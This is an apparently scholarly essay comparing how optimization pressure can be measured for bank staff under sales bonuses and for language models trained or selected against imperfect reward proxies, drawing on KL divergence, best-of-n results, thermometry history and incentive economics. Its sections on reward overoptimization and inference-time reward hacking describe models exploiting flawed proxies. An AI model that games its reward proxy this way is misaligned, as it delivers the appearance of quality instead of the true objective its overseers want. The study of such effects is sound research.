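Suppose the tent is the bank's curve under weak checks, and use it to set the value of d for each bonus. The bank then measures the gain again at $384 and $600 under strict checks. These two results determine α and β for the new curve, which we can then use to predict the gain at every other bonus.

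| Bonus | Matching d | Gain under weak checks | Gain under strict checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $384 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 (measured) |
| $600 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.875 (measured) |
| $672 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 (predicted) |
| $800 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 (predicted) |

The measured values give α = 1 and β = 0.1, so the gain should still be rising as the bonus approaches $800. If the bank finds a gain of 1.5 at $800 instead of 2.5, the proposed alignment is wrong, and stretching the dollar axis further cannot fix it without misaligning the first curve.

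If the test succeeds, two curves that aren't multiples of each other are also enough to turn an ordering of pressures into a ratio scale. Suppose both curves are quadratic in d and also quadratic in some other measure of pressure, e, with all curves starting from zero. By combining the equations, we can write both d and d² as quadratics in e. If d contained a term in e², then d² would contain one in e⁴, which is impossible. So d must be a fixed multiple of e.

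*Conjoint measurement*, which Luce and Tukey introduced in 1964, is a related method from measurement theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an experimenter varies the temperature and pressure of a gas and observes only how its volumes compare. If the comparisons satisfy certain conditions, they yield numerical scales for temperature and pressure without any prior way to measure volume. The method also applies to people's preferences for rewards that differ in size and delay. Unlike the test above, it looks for effects that add up, whereas a bonus may raise true value at first and lower it later.

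Gao and colleagues' best-of-n results form a family of this kind. The quadratic fitted the results for every proxy size they tested, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. So d is more than an arbitrary choice of axis within best-of-n. Their reinforcement-learning results form another family, in which α stays the same across proxy sizes and only β varies.

However, no single relabelling can turn the second family into the first if both equations hold exactly. It would have to make both d and d·ln d quadratics in the new variable. Their ratio, ln d, would then be a ratio of two polynomials, and a logarithm can't be written that way. A rough alignment may still be possible, because real data are noisy and cover a limited range. But this mismatch arises between two ways of optimizing the same language model against the same proxies, with the same units on both axes, and a bank and a model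 differ in many more ways.

To run the test on people, researchers would need several bonus levels under at least two levels of checking, and a separate measure of the true objective. The yearly figures from Wells Fargo don't provide this, because they are a single series in which both the sales goals and the policing changed.

### Different shapes on the same axis

Even with one model, one method and one axis, the shape of the curve depends on the proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes four patterns for best-of-n and similar methods. If true quality rises with proxy score throughout, the true reward keeps improving as n grows. If true quality falls only among the highest-scoring answers, the true reward rises and then falls, which is the familiar overoptimization curve. If true quality rises only among the highest-scoring answers, the true reward falls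 and then rises, a pattern called "reward grokking". If true quality falls with proxy score throughout, any selection lowers the true reward. KL divergence grows with n, so all four patterns also appear on a KL axis.

The paper's experiments produced the rise and fall with a proxy whose scores matched the true reward for most of 60,000 answers but were reversed among the highest-scoring ones. In another experiment, some small reward models trained on partly mislabelled comparisons disagreed with the gold model so consistently that it was best not to select at all.

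The true reward can change direction more than once as n grows, contrary to a theorem in the paper. Suppose answers are ranked by proxy score, and the true reward is 1 for those between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those above the 99.9th, and 0 for the rest. The average true reward rises from 0.40 for a single answer to 0.61 for best-of-3, falls to 0.05 for best-of-50, then climbs to 0.63 for best-of-1,000.

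An inaccurate proxy may also cause no decline. Wahi points out that adding a constant to the true reward gives a proxy with the wrong values but the right ranking, so best-of-n selects the same answers as it would with the true reward. If a bank's curve has a peak and a model's doesn't, the difference exists whatever axis we use, but it may only mean that one of them had a worse proxy. To attribute the difference to people or models, we would need to compare them under proxies with similar errors.

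### How thermometers got a common scale

Scientists once faced a similar problem with temperature, which the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce readings in degrees Celsius from three thermometers. The thermometers agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, but not at temperatures in between.

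| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All the columns put the temperatures in the same order. On the mercury thermometer, the step from the second row to the third equals the step from the third to the fourth, but on the other two the later step is larger. To find out which liquid expands evenly, we would need to know the true temperature, and to measure that we would need a liquid whose law of expansion we already knew. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement*, from the Greek word for law. The physicist Ernst Mach held that there was no fact to discover, and that equal steps of temperature had no definite meaning until scientists chose a standard fluid by convention.

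Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century natural philosopher from Geneva, tried to avoid the circularity by mixing water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should reach the midpoint, which was 40 on De Luc's 80-degree scale. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so De Luc favoured mercury. But the calculation assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton rejected this assumption and argued that the true temperature of the mixtures was higher than De Luc had calculated.

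In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest requirement, that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, as they must if that type gives true temperatures. Mercury thermometers didn't meet it. When an air thermometer read 350°C, two mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass read 360.5°C and 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. This agreement didn't prove that air expands evenly, as NYU also notes, and a thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320°C. But it gave scientists a reason to prefer air thermometers without relying on a theory of heat.

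In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo describes the pattern Chang draws from this history: scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to make better measurements and theories, and then correct the standard. Chang calls this *epistemic iteration*. For example, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers. Each instrument was open to doubt, but their results converged at around −40°C. Lord Kelvin later defined an absolute scale from the theory of heat engines and revised it after James Joule's work on energy.

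KL divergence passes something like Regnault's test within reinforcement learning, where runs with different penalties reached the same gold score at the same KL. It fails when reinforcement learning is compared with best-of-n, much as mercury thermometers failed when made from two different kinds of glass. Dollars also fail as a common measure of pressure when banks respond differently to the same bonus.

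Thermometers also had two fixed points. These were hard to establish because the boiling point shifts with air pressure and the condition of the water. After De Luc shook a flask of water for four weeks to remove dissolved air, the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled. For optimization pressure, the baseline can serve as a shared zero, but there is no second fixed point. The peak of the true objective doesn't provide one, because it moved with the size of the proxy in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

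Above all, the early experimenters could put two thermometers in the same bath. They could see that the readings differed without knowing the bath's temperature, then check whether the same correction worked in every other bath. We have no such direct way to compare a bonus with a training run. The closest equivalent would be to give people and a model the same task under the same scoring rule, but we would still have to decide what counts as pushing them equally hard.

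## What in a training run corresponds to a bonus, to stakes and to time?

We can't compare a bonus with a training run directly, but an equation might link them. If staff and models both weigh reward against a penalty for changing their usual behaviour, and that penalty follows the same formula for both, then a bonus of a given size has an exact counterpart in training.

### From a bonus to a penalty weight

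Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the distribution Q that maximizes the average reward minus a charge for distance from the baseline P:

E_Q[R] − β · KL(Q ‖ P)

Here β is the weight of the penalty, so a larger β means less pressure. (Dandapanthula and colleagues use the letter for the reciprocal of this weight.) The best Q follows the multiplication rule for idealized training, which in this notation is:

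P\*(x) = P(x) · e^(R(x)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The identity used earlier to prove the ceiling on gains, with f = R/β, turns the objective into

β · ln Z − β · KL(Q ‖ P\*)

The first term doesn't depend on Q. The second is zero when Q equals P\* and negative otherwise, so P\* is the best choice.

If the reward is b dollars for each point of a score s, then R = b·s. Behaviour then depends only on the ratio b/β, so doubling the bonus has the same effect as halving β. For a person, β is the dollar value of the effort and risk it takes to move behaviour by one nat. Dividing the bonus by β cancels the dollars, so we can compare the ratio with the one from a training run.

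For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the earlier formula for tilting becomes KL = ½(σ/β)².

| σ/β | KL (nats) | Rise in average score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |

The square root of the KL divergence is proportional to σ/β, and therefore to the bonus. This is a reason to measure push on Gao and colleagues' d axis rather than by KL or the sample count, as long as the assumptions hold.

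For small shifts, the formula works for rewards of any distribution. The pressure depends on the spread of pay, not its amount. A flat salary has no spread, so it exerts no pressure. An $800 bonus has a standard deviation of $400 if half the staff would earn it anyway, but only about $80 if one in a hundred would.

Larger shifts need the full rule. Suppose that when customers refuse a product, bankers open an account anyway in 1 percent of cases. The bank then starts paying $5 per account, and the rate rises to 4 percent. The odds have grown by a factor of 4.1. The natural logarithm of that factor is 1.42, so β is 5/1.42, or about $3.50 per nat. Raising the payment to $10 should square the factor and bring the rate to 14.7 percent. The KL divergence would then rise about tenfold, from 0.026 to 0.27 nats, while the normal formula would give a fourfold rise.

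At a second branch, which started at the same 1 percent, supervisors check accounts and the $5 payment raises the rate only to 1.5 percent. We could conclude that β is higher there, at about $12 per nat. Or β could be the same and the checks could impose an expected penalty of $3.55 per account. Both fit the data at $5, but they disagree about $10:

| Branch | Rate at $5 | Predicted rate at $10 |
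|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 4% | 14.7% |
| Supervision raises β | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Supervision adds a penalty | 1.5% | 5.9% |

A single bonus level is always enough to calculate a value for β, but testing whether that value is meaningful requires at least a second level.

### Pressure as a dial

Some theorists define optimization pressure by this kind of ratio. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) have an agent maximize λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a baseline, and they interpret λ as optimization pressure. λ is the reciprocal of β and runs from zero to infinity. Karwowski and colleagues start from a regularization strength α, which works much like β, and define pressure as e^(−α), which runs from zero to one.

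Karwowski and colleagues apply α in two ways. In the first, the agent receives the reward plus α times the entropy of its choices, so it gains by staying unpredictable. In the second, it picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the total reward it could expect if it took that action and then behaved perfectly. The two agents may behave differently at the same α, because only the first takes its own later randomness into account. They checked that their key results hold for both.

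For a single choice, rewarding entropy amounts to a KL penalty with equal baseline probabilities, and α equals β. We can then read the same agent off both dials:

| β | 1/β | e^(−β) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.905 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.951 |

Halving β always doubles the first measure. It nearly triples the second at the top of the table but raises it by only 5 percent at the bottom. A decline in true reward may therefore look gradual when plotted against one measure and abrupt when plotted against the other. Interpreting either measure also requires knowing the units of reward, since multiplying every reward by ten while leaving β unchanged makes the pressure toward higher reward ten times as strong but changes neither measure.

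Neither dial has a natural reference point between its ends. The closest is a result that Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. Their baseline is a mixture of the policies that would do best for an agent that knew nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. Under their conditions, an agent that fully maximizes its proxy does worse than this baseline unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about those wishes. But they also prove that, provided the policies in the mixture aren't all equally good, some proxy and some positive λ beat the baseline even when the proxy can carry only a little information, though the theorem doesn't give the value of that λ.

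A laboratory can adjust both the reward and the penalty, whereas a bank sets only the bonus and has to estimate β from what its staff do.

### The same equation in economics

Engineers write the KL penalty into the training objective, but applying the same penalty to an organization relies on a hypothesis about people that economists have used for decades.

Hebert (2018), in *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt*, studies business owners who raise money from investors and may then slack or gamble in ways the investors can't observe. As Krähmer (2026) describes the set-up in *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability*, the owner can choose any distribution of returns, at a cost that depends on its divergence from a baseline, with KL as a special case. Hebert shows that in the benchmark model debt minimizes the losses from slacking and gambling, and that the variance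 of the payments to investors summarizes those losses. This variance has the same role as σ² in the formula for small shifts.

Krähmer uses a different family of cost functions, in which better returns always take more effort. With a KL cost, any departure from the baseline takes effort, even one for the worse, so a banker would have to work to sell less than usual. That is an odd description of effort, although it matters less when all the pressure is upward.

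A more serious problem for the study of gaming is that the KL rule can't change the relative probabilities of outcomes that earn the same pay, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. Similarly, Mattsson and Weibull (2023), in *An analytically solvable principal-agent model*, let an agent choose any distribution over outcomes and assume that merging equally paid outcomes doesn't change the cost of effort. If a banker earns the same pay on every day with nine recorded sales, the rule predicts that a larger bonus won't change the mix of genuine and invented sales on those days. The bonus can still produce more invented sales overall by making high-sales days more common. But if the share of invented sales on nine-sale days rises, either the risk of punishment has changed or the KL cost is wrong.

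Game theorists use a related rule in *quantal response* models, where players choose better options more often but not always. In the usual version, the probability of an option is proportional to e^(payoff/β), which is the KL rule with an equal baseline for every option. Mattsson and Weibull (2000) derive choice rules of this kind from the effort of carrying out a decision. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player also responds to the error-prone choices of the others. This interaction matters where managers rank branches against each other, because the reward for gaming then depends on how much the other branches game. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013) models decision-makers with limited computing resources, using relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, as the penalty for processing.

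In *rational inattention* models, the effort goes into finding out which option is best. These models usually subtract β from the expected payoff for each nat of *mutual information*, which is the average KL divergence between how people choose in a particular situation and how they choose overall. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* shows that the best strategy again multiplies a baseline probability by e^(payoff/β). *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025) adds another factor for how common each kind of option is, since bad options are harder to avoid "when they are everywhere."

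The baseline in rational inattention is the person's own average behaviour, which shifts when the incentives change, whereas an untrained model is a fixed starting point.

### How people respond when the reward rises

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the information-cost version in the laboratory. They showed 52 people screens of 100 red and blue balls and asked whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, each worth a 1 percent chance of winning $40. Dean and Neligh paid in chances because, in standard theory, doubling someone's chance of winning doubles its value to them, while doubling the money may not. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count the balls could get every answer right.

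Accuracy rose from 67 percent at 5 points to 75 percent at 95 points. That is a rise from 0.06 to 0.13 nats of information, out of a possible 0.69. These figures are also the KL divergence of a person's right and wrong answers from fair coin tosses.

The equation predicts a far stronger response. It says that the log-odds of a correct answer equal the reward divided by β, so a reward 19 times as large should multiply the log-odds by 19. They rose by only 55 percent. If we fit β to the results at 5 points, people should have made almost no mistakes at the higher rewards:

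| Reward (points) | Observed accuracy | Prediction from the 5-point result | Prediction with a constant motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 40 | 71% | 99.7% | 70% |
| 70 | 72.5% | over 99.9% | 73% |
| 95 | 75% | over 99.9% | 75% |

Dean and Neligh found the same pattern within individuals. Out of 221 comparisons between two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the equation implies in 66 and significantly faster in 8. The individual results matter because averages can mislead here, since some people were close to guessing at every reward and others were nearly perfect even at 5 points. In *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, Caplin and Dean also found people less responsive than the equation implies.

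The last column of the table shows that the equation can fit the data if we assume people want to be right for its own sake, and that this motive is worth as much to them as 158 points. Only one of the 200 answers counted for payment, so the motive comes to about 30 cents an answer, which isn't absurd. With two fitted numbers, β and the size of the motive, the equation closely matches all four averages. If this is the right explanation, β is about 230 points per nat instead of 7, and the experiment's largest reward added only modestly to the motive people already had. Employees at a bank would likewise be under some pressure even with no bonus. Dean and Neligh instead get a better fit by changing the cost function, for example by raising the information cost to a power, but then no single β converts rewards into nats.

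A constant motive can't explain two of their other results. In one experiment, the number of red balls varied more widely and people had to say whether it was above 50. The equation predicts the same accuracy for every number above 50, because the pay is the same. But accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from the threshold. KL depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't measure how hard a distinction is to see or how hard a change in behaviour is to make.

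In the other experiment, 28 people chose between a safe option and one that paid slightly more in one state and less in the other. They picked the second option 28 percent of the time in the state that favoured it. When Dean and Neligh added a third option with a large prize in the opposite state, the figure rose to 56 percent. The new prize gave people a reason to look closely, so they noticed when the second option was better. Rational inattention allows this, but reweighting a fixed baseline doesn't, because a new option can then only take probability away from the old ones. In a bank, a bonus on mortgages might similarly lead staff to learn more about their customers and sell more savings accounts.

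Dean and Neligh do find support for the weaker claim that people maximize reward minus some cost of information. The behaviour of 81 percent of people in the reward experiment was consistent with it. But the conversion to nats depends on the form of that cost, and the assumed form did not hold.

### Training without a penalty

The equation is also hard to apply to trained models, because it requires a KL penalty and Gao and colleagues trained nearly all their models without one. With β at zero, the equation predicts that the model gives only the highest-scoring answer to each question. Real models move toward that answer over many steps, and how far they get before training stops depends on the number and size of the steps.

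In a training run without a penalty, the size of the reward hardly matters. Most laboratories update their models with an algorithm called Adam, which divides each update by a running measure of how large recent updates would have been without this division. If we multiply every reward by ten, both the update and the measure grow tenfold, so the model takes the same step as before. Gao and colleagues rely on this when they rescale their reward models after the experiments, arguing that it "likely has no impact" on reinforcement learning apart from slight differences in the details of the algorithm. Bonus size therefore has no counterpart in a run without a penalty. It does have one in a run with a penalty, because multiplying the reward but not the penalty changes the balance between them, and Adam's rescaling doesn't undo that change.

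We could try to assign a β to a penalty-free run after the fact by finding the penalty that would have stopped an ideal model where the real one stopped. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty affected the gold score like early stopping, and Marklund and colleagues class both as ways to constrain an agent. For the run that moved 10 nats and gained 2 standard deviations in proxy score, matching the ideal model's movement gives σ/β = 4.5, but matching its gain gives σ/β = 2. The run therefore corresponds to two different bonuses, one more than twice the other.

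### The incentive that people notice

A bonus scheme's incentives can only influence workers who understand them. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports an experiment at a warehouse company that paid a bonus for speed relative to a target. For a randomly selected group among 1,294 new workers, the company used current speed to set future targets, so working fast now reduced later bonuses. A model that allows for intrinsic motivation and fear of dismissal predicts that fully rational workers would slow down by at least 5.5 percent. The workers in this group slowed down by 0.1 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Similar workers had responded strongly when the company first introduced bonuses with fixed targets.

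In an online follow-up experiment with the same workforce, Abeler and colleagues asked people to describe the best strategy. Under the warehouse scheme, 19 percent mentioned the effect on future pay, compared with 44 percent under a simplified version. Average behaviour under the simplified version came very close to the rational optimum.

The reward in the equation should therefore be the one people perceive. We can't calculate it from the ratio of the actual response to the rational one, for instance by concluding that workers noticed 0.1/5.5, or 2 percent, of the incentive. Abeler and colleagues estimate that the response is far from proportional to the perceived incentive, and that even a slight lack of clarity can change behaviour a lot.

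A training algorithm receives the reward as a number, so there is no contract to misread, as there is for a worker. But part of the incentive still has little effect if designers give little weight to future rewards. Karwowski and colleagues report that the harm from a bad proxy was less severe for such short-sighted agents. A misread contract and a low weight on future rewards both make the stated incentive larger than the pressure it produces. Designers choose that weight and know it exactly, whereas a company has to find out what its workers have understood.

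### Threats of dismissal

Stakes such as dismissal or the closure of a school depend on a threshold. An employee who falls below the target loses a large amount L, and one who barely clears it is as safe as one who clears it by a lot. Under the equation, the threat multiplies the odds of meeting the target by e^(L/β) but doesn't change the relative probabilities of scores on the same side of the target.

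Take a threat worth three times β, which multiplies the odds by 20, and normally distributed scores:

| Target (standard deviations above average) | Share meeting it at baseline | Share under the threat | KL (nats) | Largest possible KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 16% | 79% | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.6% | 0.05 | 6.6 |

The same threat moves behaviour almost twenty times as far with the middle target as with the hardest one. At the middle target, making the threat worse by doubling L raises the KL divergence from 0.98 to 1.75 nats, but no threat can raise it past 1.8, because at that point everyone meets the target. Doubling a bonus per point, by contrast, quadruples the KL divergence, with no such limit.

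A single value of β, which physicists would call a temperature, can't summarize a scheme that combines a bonus with a threat. We would also need to know the size of the threatened loss and the position of the target. Wells Fargo staff blamed fear of dismissal more than the bonus, so a figure based on the payout table would miss much of the pressure on them.

Dismissal also shifts the distribution of scores by changing who is measured, even if the remaining staff do nothing differently. If a bank fires everyone below a target that half the staff miss, the shift is 0.69 nats. This is selection, and it is more like drawing several answers from a model and keeping the best than like training the model.

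### Years, feedback rounds and gradient steps

In a training run without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If staff behaviour also drifted quadratically over time, we might be able to match the two curves and work out how many steps correspond to a year.

At Wells Fargo, the share of funded accounts fell from 90 to 80 percent over seven years, a KL divergence of 0.044 nats, whose square root is 0.21. If a training run reaches 4 nats after 1,000 steps and its square root grows by 0.002 per step, it passes the bank's figure after about 105 steps, or 15 steps per year. A run with updates half as large would need 30 steps per year. Gao and colleagues point out that their training method limits how far each update can move from the last few, which makes KL grow much more slowly. With an explicit penalty, the divergence levels off, and if it does so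 below 0.044 nats, no number of steps matches seven years at the bank. The bank's figure also depends on how we classify accounts, and would be larger if we distinguished more kinds.

A quadratic KL curve for the bank wouldn't show that the two processes have anything in common, because anything that drifts at a steady pace produces a roughly quadratic curve as long as the shift is small. The funded share would produce one if it fell by equal amounts each year. We can infer from the quadratic shape that the movement kept going in one direction, but not how fast it went.

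A year may correspond more closely to a *feedback round*, in which developers collect new human judgments, train a new reward model on them and continue from there. Gao and colleagues estimate the effect of such rounds by assuming that the square root of KL adds up across rounds and that the coefficients of their reinforcement-learning equation stay the same. Under these assumptions, splitting a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by d·ln k times the coefficient that bends the curve. With the made-up coefficients of 1 and 0.2 and a total distance of 10, the gain is 5.4 in one round and 8.2 in four. Adding rounds at the same total distance therefore reduces the damage, although adding steps within a round eventually increases it.

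Years under a target may involve something like feedback rounds, as when a school's exam is rewritten each year, or more steps against a fixed proxy, as when the exam stays the same. Wells Fargo raised its sales goals but kept counting products, so its seven years were closer to one long round under increasing pressure.

A year also doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of learning. Abeler and colleagues ran a second warehouse experiment with 1,447 workers over ten months, to give them more time to discover that fast work would raise their targets. The workers slowed down by 1 percent on average, and the slowdown didn't grow significantly during the experiment.

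## Can elasticities replace a common unit?

A percentage change isn't measured in dollars, nats or steps, so we can compare a 1 percent drop in workers' speed with a 1 percent change in anything else. Economists use this in the *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity for each 1 percent change in another. If a 10 percent larger bonus raises a bank's sales by 2 percent, the elasticity of sales with respect to the bonus is 0.2. It stays at 0.2 if the bank pays in euros or counts sales by the dozen. We could therefore calculate one elasticity for a bank and another for a training run without converting dollars into nats.

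For small changes, the elasticity of y with respect to x is

(dy/y) / (dx/x) = d ln y / d ln x

For large changes, the calculations below divide the change in ln y by the change in ln x, unless a source uses plain percentages.

### The choice of axis returns

An elasticity does not depend on the unit of an axis, but it does depend on whether the axis shows a quantity or its square root. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n equation, the gain in gold score is almost proportional to d, the square root of KL, as long as d is small. Raising d by 1 percent then raises the gain by about 1 percent, so the elasticity with respect to d is about 1. The same change raises KL by about 2 percent, so the elasticity with respect to KL is about ½. To choose between these numbers, we would already have to know whether d or KL is the better measure of pressure.

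We also learn very little about the model from the elasticity of 1, because any curve that leaves zero in a straight line has that elasticity at the start, whether it is steep or nearly flat.

Further along, the elasticities still differ. With the made-up coefficients of 1 and 0.2, the elasticity of the gain at d = 1, or roughly best-of-6, is 0.75 with respect to d, 0.38 with respect to KL and 0.32 with respect to n. All three fall to zero at the peak and are negative beyond it, because changing the axis can alter an elasticity's size but not its sign.

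### Percentages need a true zero

Suppose training raises a model's average reward score from 2 to 2.2, a rise of 10 percent. Reward scores have no true zero, so we could add 5 to all of them, and the same improvement, now from 7 to 7.2, would be a rise of only about 3 percent. Measuring gains from the baseline gives us a zero, but we then have to measure people's gains the same way, which can change their elasticities severalfold.

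Shares cause a different problem because they have a natural zero at both ends, so the elasticity depends on which end the analyst measures from. Suppose a bank doubles its bonus and the share of new accounts that customers fund drops from 90 to 80 percent. The funded share has an elasticity of −0.17, but the unfunded share doubles from 10 to 20 percent, an elasticity of 1. From the same data, one analyst could report that customers' use of their accounts hardly responds to the bonus, and another that gaming rises in proportion to it. Odds avoid this problem because the two elasticities differ only in sign. The odds that an account is funded fall from 9 to 4, an elasticity of −1.17, and the odds that it is unfunded have an elasticity of +1.17.

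### A ratio that no relabelling changes

One combination of elasticities doesn't depend on how we measure pressure. Let x be the pressure, S the gain in the proxy and T the gain in the true objective. If we relabel x smoothly as z, the chain rule multiplies both elasticities by the same factor, d ln x / d ln z. The factor cancels when we divide one by the other:

(elasticity of T) / (elasticity of S) = d ln T / d ln S

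We can illustrate this numerically with the same gold curve at d = 1, assuming that the proxy gain is proportional to d, as it is under ideal tilting with normally distributed scores.

| Measure of pressure | Elasticity of gold gain | Elasticity of proxy gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| KL | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| n | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The ratio is 1 where a 1 percent increase in proxy gain brings a 1 percent increase in true gain. It is zero at the peak of the true objective and negative during overoptimization. In this example, it starts at 1, falls to 0.75 at d = 1 and zero at d = 2.5, and reaches −3 at d = 4.

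The ratio still depends on where each vertical axis has its zero. Adding 1 to every gold value changes the ratio at d = 1 to 0.33, although its sign stays the same. Using differences instead of percentages would remove the need for a zero but bring back the units. The ratio is also undefined if the proxy doesn't move. Most importantly, it cancels out pressure instead of measuring it, so a bank and a model that both have a ratio of 0.75 may have faced very different amounts of pressure.

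In American hospitals, the ratio seems to be close to zero. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays hospitals a set price for each group of diagnoses. A hospital can raise its income by "upcoding", which means moving patients from low-paying to high-paying groups on paper (NBER, *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements*). *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) examines a 1988 reform that brought large price changes for 43 percent of Medicare admissions. Hospitals responded mainly by upcoding, and for-profit hospitals did so most. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the diagnoses whose prices had risen most, or gave those patients more intensive or better care.

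If recorded diagnoses are the proxy and the care behind them is the true objective, the proxy responded to the prices and the true objective mostly didn't. This holds whether we measure pressure by the price, its logarithm or the hospital's profit margin.

### What more money buys

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, measured how hard people work at several rates of pay. They recruited 9,861 people online, in groups of about 550, to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Each pair of presses scored one point. Everyone received a dollar, and people in some groups also earned a bonus that depended on their score.

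| Bonus per 100 points | Mean score | Elasticity of score | Elasticity of gain over no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,521 | – | – |
| 0.1 cents | 1,883 | undefined | undefined |
| 1 cent | 2,029 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 4 cents | 2,132 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 10 cents | 2,175 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Each elasticity compares a row with the row above it. The first tenth of a cent produced 55 percent of the total rise in scores, but that step has no elasticity because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms.

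The last two columns differ by a factor of about four because only the last one subtracts the 1,521 points that people scored for no bonus. That column is the one to compare with a model, because Gao and colleagues also measure gains from the baseline. Under ideal tilting with normally distributed scores, the gain in the average score is proportional to the size of the reward, so its elasticity is 1. People's gains had an elasticity of 0.07 to 0.15. This may be partly because tilting under a normal distribution has no maximum score, while DellaVigna and Pope's pilot study suggested that nobody can physically score more than 3,500 points in ten minutes.

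DellaVigna and Pope explain the scores with a model in which people weigh the bonus p, plus a private motive s, against the cost of effort. They tried two cost functions. With a *power* cost, the cost of scoring e points grows as e^(1+γ), and the best choice is

e = ((s + p)/k)^(1/γ)

where k sets the scale of the cost. The elasticity of effort with respect to s + p is then always 1/γ. A quadratic cost of total effort would mean γ = 1 and an elasticity of 1, but DellaVigna and Pope estimate γ at 33, for an elasticity of 0.03. With an *exponential* cost, each tenfold increase in s + p adds the same number of points, so the elasticity declines as people work harder.

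Both functions fit the scores at 0, 1 and 10 cents exactly, as they must with three free parameters. They also predict the other two scores well. The power version gives 2,116 at 4 cents and 1,893 at 0.1 cents, and the exponential version gives nearly the same scores. If we extrapolate from the published averages to $10 per 100 points, a hundred times the largest bonus in the experiment, the power cost predicts about 2,500 points and the exponential cost about 2,470. That 30-point difference is about one standard error for a group of this size, so finding out whether the elasticity is constant or declining would take a much larger experiment.

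The two functions differ more in their estimates of people's motivation without a bonus. Fitted to the same averages, the power cost implies a private motive worth 0.00007 cents per 100 points, and the exponential cost implies about 0.0003 cents, nearly five times as much. The power estimate also depends on the statistical method. When DellaVigna and Pope used individual scores and allowed people to differ, γ fell from 33 to 20, which raises the elasticity from 0.03 to 0.05.

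An incentive can have an effect even when the elasticity with respect to its size is close to zero. Two groups worked to earn donations for the Red Cross, one at 1 cent per 100 points and the other at 10 cents. They scored 1,907 and 1,918 points, an elasticity of only 0.002. Yet both groups scored about 25 percent more than people who worked for no bonus.

At very low pay, even the sign of the effect on effort may depend on the setting. Some of the six earlier papers DellaVigna and Pope reviewed found that a tiny payment reduced effort, while others found a sizeable increase. On average, the 208 academics who gave them forecasts underestimated the score at 0.1 cents by more than 200 points.

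### When stakes rise a hundredfold

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) offered much larger sums in *Cognitive Biases*. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems that people often get wrong. Some could earn $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, which was more than the median participant's monthly income.

The larger bonus raised the time students spent on a problem by 39 percent, an elasticity of 0.07. Accuracy rose significantly in only one of six tasks, a pair of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, where it went from 38 to 48 percent, an elasticity of 0.05. Of the other five tasks, the data rule out improvements of more than 3 or 4 percentage points in the two most abstract, but an improvement of up to 18 points remains possible in one of the others.

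The elasticity therefore depends on whether we measure effort or results. It also depends on the starting stakes, because students who could earn $1.30 spent about as long on each problem as they had on earlier problems without a bonus. Enke and colleagues suggest that most of these problems require looking at them the right way, which extra effort doesn't easily produce. Low elasticities in tasks like these are weak evidence about gaming, which may take no special insight. Experiments on lying have compared stakes that differ 500-fold.

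### Rules and enforcement

Public economists study the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage change in the income people report for each 1 percent change in the share of an extra dollar that they keep after tax. Suppose a tax rise reduces that share by 10 percent and reported income falls by 5 percent, an elasticity of 0.5. Some people work less, some claim more deductions and some hide income. If the government then abolishes the deductions and audits more returns, the same tax rise might reduce reported income by only 1 percent, an elasticity of 0.1, even though the taxpayers and their attitude to work are the same. *The Optimal Elasticity of Taxable Income* (Slemrod and Kopczuk, 2002) makes this argument and treats the elasticity as something a government partly chooses.

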